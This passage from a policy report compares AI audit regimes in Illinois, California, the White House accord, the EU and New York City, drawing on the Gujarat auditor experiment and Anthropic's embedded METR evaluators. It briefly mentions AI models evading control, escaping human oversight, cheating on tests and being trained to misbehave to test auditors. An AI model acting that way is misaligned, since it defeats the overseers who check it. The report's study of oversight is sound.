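| EU AI Act, self-assessment | Most other listed high-risk systems, including hiring tools | The same requirements, checked by the provider | The provider's own records | Basic details | The provider must fix the fault, and authorities can order a withdrawal or a fine |
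| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Compliance with the law's duties and with codes of conduct | All relevant data and premises | A redacted report and the company's reply | The company must respond within a month, and the European Commission can investigate |

### Who has to hire an auditor in Illinois

The Illinois House passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) by 110 votes to 0, and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

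The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The company that makes the job-scoring model would meet neither test. A well-funded start-up could exceed the computing threshold and still be exempt from the audit while its revenue was low, however capable its model was.

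Law firms disagree about when the Act starts. Cooley gives 1 January 2028, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later. The text of the Act supports the second reading:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The Act as a whole, including reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, protection for whistleblowers and a yearly disclosure statement |
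| 1 January 2028 | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework |
| 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if that is later | Large developers must retain an auditor every year |

A frontier developer whose revenue first passed $500 million during 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, so its audit duty would begin on 1 April. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so if a company hires its first auditor late in 2028, the public may not see a report until 2029.

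### What the Illinois audit covers

The Act requires the auditor to check compliance with only one of its sections, although Latham & Watkins and Cooley both describe the audit as covering the whole Act. That section covers the safety framework, the reports that accompany new models, the summaries of internal risk that go to the state, and the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the whistleblower rules are in other sections. An auditor would therefore examine whether the company has a procedure for responding to incidents, but would not have to check whether it reported each one on time.

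The framework concerns catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition does not cover discrimination or faulty medical advice.

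Within those limits, the developer writes most of the criteria. It must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it secures unreleased models, but the Act does not set the thresholds itself. A company could set a very high threshold, follow its framework and receive a good report. If it later loosens the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

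The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The auditor must also describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, which should help readers notice when a conclusion depends on a few documents.

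### Access, publication and penalties in Illinois

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not specify whether "materials" include the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to re-run the developer's tests might have to argue that the audit requires access to the model.

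Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a redacted copy and a general summary of the findings on its website. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years.

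The Act entitles the state's emergency management agency and attorney general to see the report on request, but they too receive a redacted copy. The attorney general could presumably demand the full version in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

The attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A critical audit report is not in itself an offence. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act creates no right for private citizens to sue over violations.

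These sums are small for the companies concerned. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at their second assurance level would cost $1 million or more, so a first fine for skipping an audit might cost less than a thorough audit. The threat of bad publicity may matter more, especially to a developer that sells to banks and governments.

### California's rules for auditors and Virginia's study

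California has started by establishing a framework for third-party AI auditors. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations". California's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 what expertise and independence these organisations need, how they apply, and when the state should suspend them. Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, nobody has to hire one to develop or operate AI in California. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

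An earlier version of the bill offered developers a much larger incentive, civil immunity for harms caused by a model that a designated private body had certified (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations*, 2025). Immunity would have encouraged companies to seek certification without a mandate, but it would also have rewarded them for finding the most lenient certifier, and injured people could have lost the right to compensation. Under the final law, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a case about harm.

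AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses "covered" for audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and the agency can remove offenders from the registry and refer them to the attorney general.

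Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards the infrastructure for later audit requirements. But Illinois requires developers to start hiring auditors before that infrastructure is complete, on the day California's criteria are due and a year before the registry is due.

Virginia's HB 797 goes less far and imposes no duty on developers or auditors. It began as a plan to license verification organisations, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026). The enacted version, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), only orders a legislative commission to study whether such a scheme is feasible, what it would cost and whether usable measures of risk exist. The commission's report was due by 1 November 2026.

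### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The accord gave no dates, so the companies and the government's AI task force agreed some on 3 December, as Stan reports.

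| Layer | What the company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| 2. Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
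| 3. External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| 4. Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

All of this remains voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding, and Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding". The companies set no date for the auditors to finish. They may also hire auditors a month before their minimum standards for controls exist. If so, the auditors will first have to agree with each company on what to measure.

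The accord goes further than Illinois because its auditors are supposed to judge whether controls work, not only whether a company followed its own framework. It also takes effect a year earlier. But the findings go to a committee of the company's board, and the layers don't require the company to publish them or send them to a regulator. A company that ignored its auditor would not break any new rule, although US consumer protection law can sometimes apply to a company that misleads the public about its promises.

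The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Congress had not done so by early December. A 2025 proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to a federal testing programme before release. The VET AI Act, first introduced in 2024, would direct NIST, the standards institute, to write voluntary guidelines for outside assessors. Bills still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

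OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal law that includes third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint lists obligations without spelling out the earlier steps that audits and comparable safety reports depend on.

Illinois's audit law, SB 315, lets developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. The federal document must require independent audits that are at least substantially as strict as those in SB 315. The accord would probably not qualify, because it imposes no requirements.

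### High-risk AI in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires providers to complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market, and to repeat it after a substantial modification. An outside body takes part in the assessment only for some kinds of system.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
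| Certain biometric systems, such as remote identification and emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied recognised standards and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The July 2026 amendment set these dates. The original law would have applied most of these duties from August 2026 and the product rules from August 2027.

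The company selling the job-scoring model would therefore assess itself. It would check its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, sign a declaration of conformity, put the CE mark on the product and enter the system in an EU database. No outsider would have to look at the cleaning log. If the company believed its test result of 0.87, it could sign the declaration in good faith and sell the model. National authorities can later demand documents and test the system, but they first have to suspect a problem. For a large company, the fine for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

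For biometric systems, a notified body can examine the training and test data, require further tests or run its own tests. If everything else proves insufficient, it can demand access to the trained model and its parameters. It can also refuse the certificate, which blocks the system from being sold. A public authority takes the notified body's place when police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system.

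The delay in European standards makes outside assessment of biometric systems more likely. A provider can choose self-assessment only if it has applied recognised standards that cover the Act's technical requirements, and in late 2026 the only standard with legal effect dealt with quality management. If the other standards are still missing in December 2027 and the Commission has not issued its own specifications, all providers of these systems will need an outside assessment.

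The Act sets different rules for general-purpose models. Providers of the most powerful ones must evaluate and test them, but do not have to hire an auditor. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they search for a qualified one and cannot find any. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

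Vietnam's AI law requires conformity assessments, audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes, according to Cooley.

### What the first platform audits found

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the longest record of compulsory yearly audits of large technology companies. Its audits cover how platforms handle illegal content, advertising, recommendations and risks to society, so they examine some AI systems, but only as part of a larger service. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, must provide access to relevant data and premises, and must publish the report within three months of receiving it. The platform can remove confidential details from the public version, but the Commission and a national regulator still get the complete report. In Illinois, regulators would not automatically get the complete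 report.

The first reports came out in late November 2024. Auditors rate each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative, and one negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. Several platforms therefore received negative opinions even though they had passed on most duties. Auditors gave no conclusion on some duties, for instance because the Commission was already investigating the same question.

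The overall opinion was thus a poor guide to how serious a platform's problems were, since a minor failure and a major one had the same effect on it. The auditors also had to interpret vague duties. Platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to society, and in the first year no court decisions or earlier audits showed what that meant. Illinois auditors will face a similar problem with "substantially complied", and they will have less guidance. The Commission issued detailed rules on how to conduct platform audits, whereas the Illinois law refers only to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

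If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it will not. The Commission can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law. The first such fine was €120 million, against the social network X in December 2025. The Commission had opened the investigation behind it almost a year before the first audit reports appeared, so the fine mainly shows what the regulator can do without the audits.

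### Whether audits should be compulsory

The main argument for requiring audits by law is that a developer who volunteers for one can decide what the auditor examines, when, and who reads the result, as OpenAI largely did in METR's investigation. The developer can also stop inviting auditors after a bad report. A legal duty to undergo yearly audits removes some of these choices and lets readers compare one year with the next. Cooley sees a further benefit in requiring companies to demonstrate that their risk management works, rather than only document it. Frontier AI laws in California and New York require only the documents.

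Supporters of AI audits often compare them to financial audits. At a hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition argued that business could not function without audited accounts, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings. The comparison supports outside checking in general more than any particular AI audit, because accountants have had decades to agree on how to record a sale or a debt.

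At the same hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature. It argued that AI auditing has no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, so a registry would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. The legislature delayed the registry from 2027 to 2029, which gives the state time to write criteria first. The problem is more pressing in Illinois, where Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI researchers may lack auditing experience.

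This objection is strongest against a law that would require auditors to certify a model as safe, since there is no agreed way to establish that. Illinois requires auditors to answer easier questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether the responsible manager saw the results before release. A competent auditor can settle these from records and interviews. The narrow scope makes the law workable by 2028, but it is also the main reason the public will learn less from a good report than many people will assume.

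Cost is a weaker objection for the companies the law covers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which is 0.06% to 0.12% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. Staff time and security arrangements would add to this. The same bill would be a serious burden for a company with $5 million in revenue, so extending the mandate to small developers would require a much cheaper kind of audit.

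Companies may worry more about what the reports reveal. Cooley warns that a report could become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to review how legal privilege applies to audits. For the public, this exposure is partly the purpose of an audit, but it may also lead staff to write less down or route sensitive work through lawyers, leaving the auditor with poorer evidence. Illinois can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so the safest response for a cautious legal department is to promise less in that framework.

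Lawyers also disagree about whether state laws conflict. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, considers the laws of California, New York and Illinois substantially harmonised and, in practice, a national standard. The details of the laws mostly support the second view. All three use the same computing and revenue thresholds, and Latham & Watkins expect existing compliance programmes to need only modest changes. The deadlines for reporting incidents differ (72 hours in Illinois and New York, 15 days in California), but a company can meet all three by reporting within 72 hours.

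Audits could create more work for developers if several states required them under different criteria, because a developer might then need a separate report for each state. California has tried to limit this by telling its agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards and, where feasible, to accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements.

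## Auditor independence, payment and competence

Under the Illinois law, the White House accord and the EU's rules for large platforms, the audited company chooses its own auditor and normally pays for the audit. This arrangement is also common in financial accounting, credit rating and food safety. It gives auditors a reason to please the organisations they check, and a client can benefit from this even if it never asks anyone to lie.

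### How clients influence their auditors

Suppose the company that makes the job-scoring model asks two firms for quotes. One offers to test whatever applications the company supplies. The other also wants to read the data-cleaning log and charges twice as much. The company hires the cheaper firm, which reports a ratio of 0.87 and never learns about the 1,800 missing applications. The company and the auditor can both truthfully say that nobody interfered with the audit. But if most companies choose this way, thorough firms lose business and a reputation for leniency helps auditors win clients.

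An auditor who hopes to keep a client for ten years risks losing nine years of fees by writing a harsh first report. An auditor that also does consulting for the client has more to lose, since a firm that earns $50,000 from an audit and $500,000 from advising the same company could lose both. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that a firm may judge controls it helped to design. If the audited company also controls publication, it can remove much of any criticism the auditor still makes.

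Evidence from credit ratings suggests that who pays for a rating can affect it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The paper also cites psychologists who argue that people deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try, so hiring honest auditors may not be enough.

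### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested whether changing the terms auditors work under would make them report more truthfully. They worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an Indian state where highly polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor every year since 1996. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

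The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant.

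All 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, entered the experiment. The researchers randomly chose 233 for new terms and left 240 under the old ones. The new terms had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
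- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old terms. The auditors' readings at these plants averaged 0.30 standard deviations too low (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary). In 29% of cases, the auditor had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because they were less likely to attract attention there.

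Relative to the repeat measurements, auditors under the new terms reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than auditors under the old terms did, closing at least half of the gap. They were also 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, which implies a rate of about 6%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of terms, and these firms reported more truthfully where the central pool paid them, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

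In a survey about six months after the last audit visits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new terms. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for large violations.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed, though other evidence from the study suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if there were no repeat measurements. An auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency without random assignment, and an assigned auditor could not afford to do the work without an adequate fee. The money came from research funds, so the experiment did not test whether companies would accept a permanent charge. Under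 either set of terms, about three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year.

### What carries over to AI

The experiment's lessons apply best to routine audits, such as the audit of the job-scoring model. Many companies sell hiring tools, the four-fifths rule sets a numerical limit, and a second team could cheaply repeat the calculation. In one respect, AI is easier to check than a factory, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can keep the tested version of a model and let someone else run the same test on it. That person would also need the original records.

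Pollution inspectors in Gujarat had accepted instruments and legal limits, but two competent teams auditing a frontier AI developer may disagree about whether its safeguards against cyberattacks are adequate. Paying auditors for agreeing with a second team could therefore reward conventional opinions instead of accurate ones. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, far more than could now audit a frontier developer. An auditor assigned to an AI company would see trade secrets, so the company could have legitimate reasons to object to a particular firm.

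The penalties differ too. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant and have its water and electricity cut off. A developer that breaks the Illinois law can be fined at most $1 million for a first violation, so truthful audit reports might change a developer's conduct less than a plant's.

Where no reliable second measurement exists, planted faults could be used to test auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A public body could give AI auditors a set of records with a forged approval, or a model trained to misbehave in a known way, and count how many noticed the fault. This would test competence and diligence, but an auditor who passed could still be lenient with a paying client.

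### Evaluators inside AI companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asks every frontier AI developer to let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company with ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its training methods and finished models are safe. Amodei presents this as the first of three steps towards slowing AI development, because outsiders would otherwise have no way to verify a slowdown. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

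Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. However, Krywko reports that Anthropic can redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, though it cannot remove a finding just because the finding is unfavourable.

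Permanent access would address the shortage of time and information that limited METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI. But the evaluators would share offices with the people they assess. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of technology law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that evaluators would go to staff drinks on Fridays and come to see employees almost as friends, which would make criticism difficult.

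Both also distrust the redaction terms. Chiodo said a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to become "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

The comparison with banking is also weak because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot dismiss them, whereas Anthropic can withdraw its evaluators' access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a hostile blog post, makes this point and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. It takes no cash from AI developers but accepts free use of their models. None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, but Chiodo's concern about friendships applies even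 before the evaluators start working inside the company.

### The first results from Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

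METR published two reports on 5 November that give some support to both sides. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic did not prevent METR from publishing this unwelcome conclusion.

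The second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This reason is partly commercial, as Edwards predicted, although Anthropic could also argue that speeding up rivals would increase the danger.

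METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also listed important evidence that it could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so they have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree.

METR had earlier worked under stricter terms, which let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Under those terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers had seen only its internal report. Better access can thus lead to more redaction, because evaluators learn more that the company wants to keep secret.

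In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She wants evidence about risk to be public because shared standards cannot develop from private judgements. On this view, an evaluator's independence matters less than whether other researchers can check the reasoning.

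It is too early to tell whether working inside Anthropic will make METR more lenient. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed that legislation cover both auditing and embedded evaluators. A legal requirement could stop a company from expelling evaluators after a bad report, if the law also governed how the company replaced them.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves unsolved |
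|---|---|---|
| Central assignment | Companies can no longer shop for a lenient auditor | Somebody has to judge which auditors are competent and safe to trust with secrets |
| Pooled funding | A harsh report no longer costs the auditor the client's fees | Donors or the fund's managers may have their own interests |
| Disclosure of ties | Readers can allow for a possible bias | The auditor still has the same reason to be lenient |
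| Waiting periods between jobs | Auditors have less reason to please a future employer | Fewer experienced people can work as auditors |
| Registration | The state can exclude auditors it knows to be bad | Somebody must first notice the bad work |
| Public inspection of auditors | Careless or false work becomes riskier | Inspectors need the same scarce expertise as auditors |

Disclosure, waiting periods and registration are the easiest to introduce because the company can still choose and pay its auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent research on other ways to pay auditors.

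Gujarat's old system shows the risk of relying on registration alone. Auditors were certified, subject to a three-year limit and threatened with removal, but they still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. California's planned registry could have the same weakness unless the state checks some of the registered auditors' work.

As Duflo and colleagues recount, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed the financial auditors of US public companies under a non-profit body with the power to decide who may audit, investigate auditors and fine them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not. Companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

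Anthropic's proposed policy framework would require an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. According to The Decoder, the framework also proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to prevent "evaluator shopping". No such system exists yet, so Anthropic chose its own evaluator, METR. To protect trade secrets, the assigning body could choose from a short list of firms with approved security and let a developer object to one of them if it gives reasons. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that some proposals would replace the market for auditors with a single independent testing organisation or a government body. That would end evaluator shopping, but a mistake or political pressure at that one body would affect every audit.

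Money should not be the main obstacle to pooled funding. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second assurance level costs $1 million or more, so auditing each of the six companies that signed the White House accord once would cost about $6 million at the low end. Donations can also replace client fees. METR reported in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But donors can withdraw their support, so a levy on developers would be a steadier source if a public body collected it and decided who received it.

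Insurers could also pay for audits. Miles Brundage told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, that insurers might require audits before covering AI companies or businesses that depend on AI. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has reason to want an accurate report. However, this applies only to losses it has agreed to cover, and it might care little about harm to a rejected job applicant who never sues.

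The Gujarat results support combining auditor assignment, independent payment and repeat checks, because these changes worked together. For frontier AI, repeat checks should start with findings that a second team can reproduce, such as test scores and approval dates. Broader judgements about risk will need published reasoning or a second opinion instead.

### Who is qualified to audit AI

These remedies will do little if too few people can perform the audits. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column on a news site for accountants, Bramwell (2026) writes that the profession the Illinois law depends on "does not exist". Kahn reports that few people have both the technical and governance knowledge needed, and that AI companies often hire them away with lucrative offers.

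METR had about 35 employees in September, according to Gyges, and not all of them evaluate models. It would need 36 people to place six at each of the six companies that signed the accord. Chiodo set an even more demanding standard, telling Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team because it cannot audit a role that none of its members understands.

Several professions want the work, and each would gain from rules that favour its own skills:

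| Who | What they are best placed to check | What they may miss | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and assurance firms | Records, approvals and internal controls | A test that measures the wrong thing | Audit fees, and consulting for the same clients |
| Security assessors | Access controls and resistance to intruders | Harmful behaviour that does not involve a break-in | Sales of tests and certificates |
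| Technical laboratories | What models can do and how they might cheat on tests | Gaps in a company's governance records | Demand for their tests, and continued access to models |

Avani Desai, who heads the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, argues that the assurance profession has spent decades developing rules on independence, competence and quality control. She accepts that technical evaluators understand models better than auditors do, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Her recommendations include minimum qualifications, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. These safeguards are sensible, but they could also help Schellman against newer competitors because it already sells accredited AI assurance.

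EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stresses expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Her company also has an interest, because it is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company, are combining their skills in a joint service, according to Desai. It pairs an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. AIUC is an insurer that also writes AI standards. According to Kahn, it has donated to AVERI, the non-profit institute that Brundage founded to promote frontier audits. AVERI does not plan to perform audits itself, but AIUC could benefit if more companies had to undergo them.

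Brundage suggests building teams from audit firms, security testers, AI safety non-profits and universities. One team member has to be responsible for the overall conclusion. Otherwise, in the hiring example, the accountant and the engineer could each approve their own part without either asking about the missing applications.

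## What New York's hiring audit law produced

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring independent audits of some hiring software. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) identifies the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Two research teams have studied the reports that employers published, and the State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, has examined how the city enforces the law. Few employers have published a report, and many of the reports contain little information about how the software treats applicants.

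### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses statistics or AI to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates, if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's final rule, reproduced with the law in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), software meets that condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

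The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law applies to jobs based at least part of the time in a New York City office, and to remote jobs linked to one. It covers tools used in early screening as well as in the final choice, but not software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply.

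An employer or employment agency that uses a covered tool must do the following:

- ensure that an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year;
- post a summary on its website, including the number of applicants and the results for each group;
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess.

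The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. A candidate who objects to the software may be able to avoid it only by not applying.

These duties fall on the employer, so the bank in the earlier example would be responsible for the job-scoring model even though a software company built it. The software company can arrange an audit for its customers to use. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or the software company. But DCWP does not approve auditors, so the companies can choose whom to hire.

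The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day. A bad audit result does not violate Local Law 144, so the bank could publish the ratio of 0.76 from the earlier example and keep using the model. Other anti-discrimination laws would still apply, but DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

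### How to read an impact ratio

Local Law 144 audits centre on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

Suppose a tool selects 12 of 40 women (30%) and 16 of 40 men (40%). The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.75, below the customary four-fifths mark, but selecting one more woman would have raised it to 0.81. In groups this small, a tool equally likely to select a man or a woman would still produce a gap of four or more people about 40% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of bias.

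With 4,000 applicants in each group and the same rates, the ratio would again be 0.75, but chance alone would produce a gap that large in far fewer than one sample in a billion. Large samples can also reveal a real gap in a tool that passes the four-fifths test. If the tool selected 36% of 4,000 women and 40% of 4,000 men, the ratio would be 0.90, but chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one sample in 4,000.

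Readers need the number of applicants as well as the ratio, because one selection can noticeably change the ratio for a small group. Employers have to publish both, but DCWP has set no test for statistical significance. In one of the city's own sample audits, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some unreliable figures but leaves the smallest groups without a ratio.

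The impact ratio does not measure whether a tool can identify good employees, since even a lottery would give every large group a ratio close to 1.00. The required calculations also leave out age, disability and pregnancy. If a scoring model treated a career gap as zero experience, it could reject many people who had been seriously ill, and the audit would detect this only if the effect differed by sex or race.

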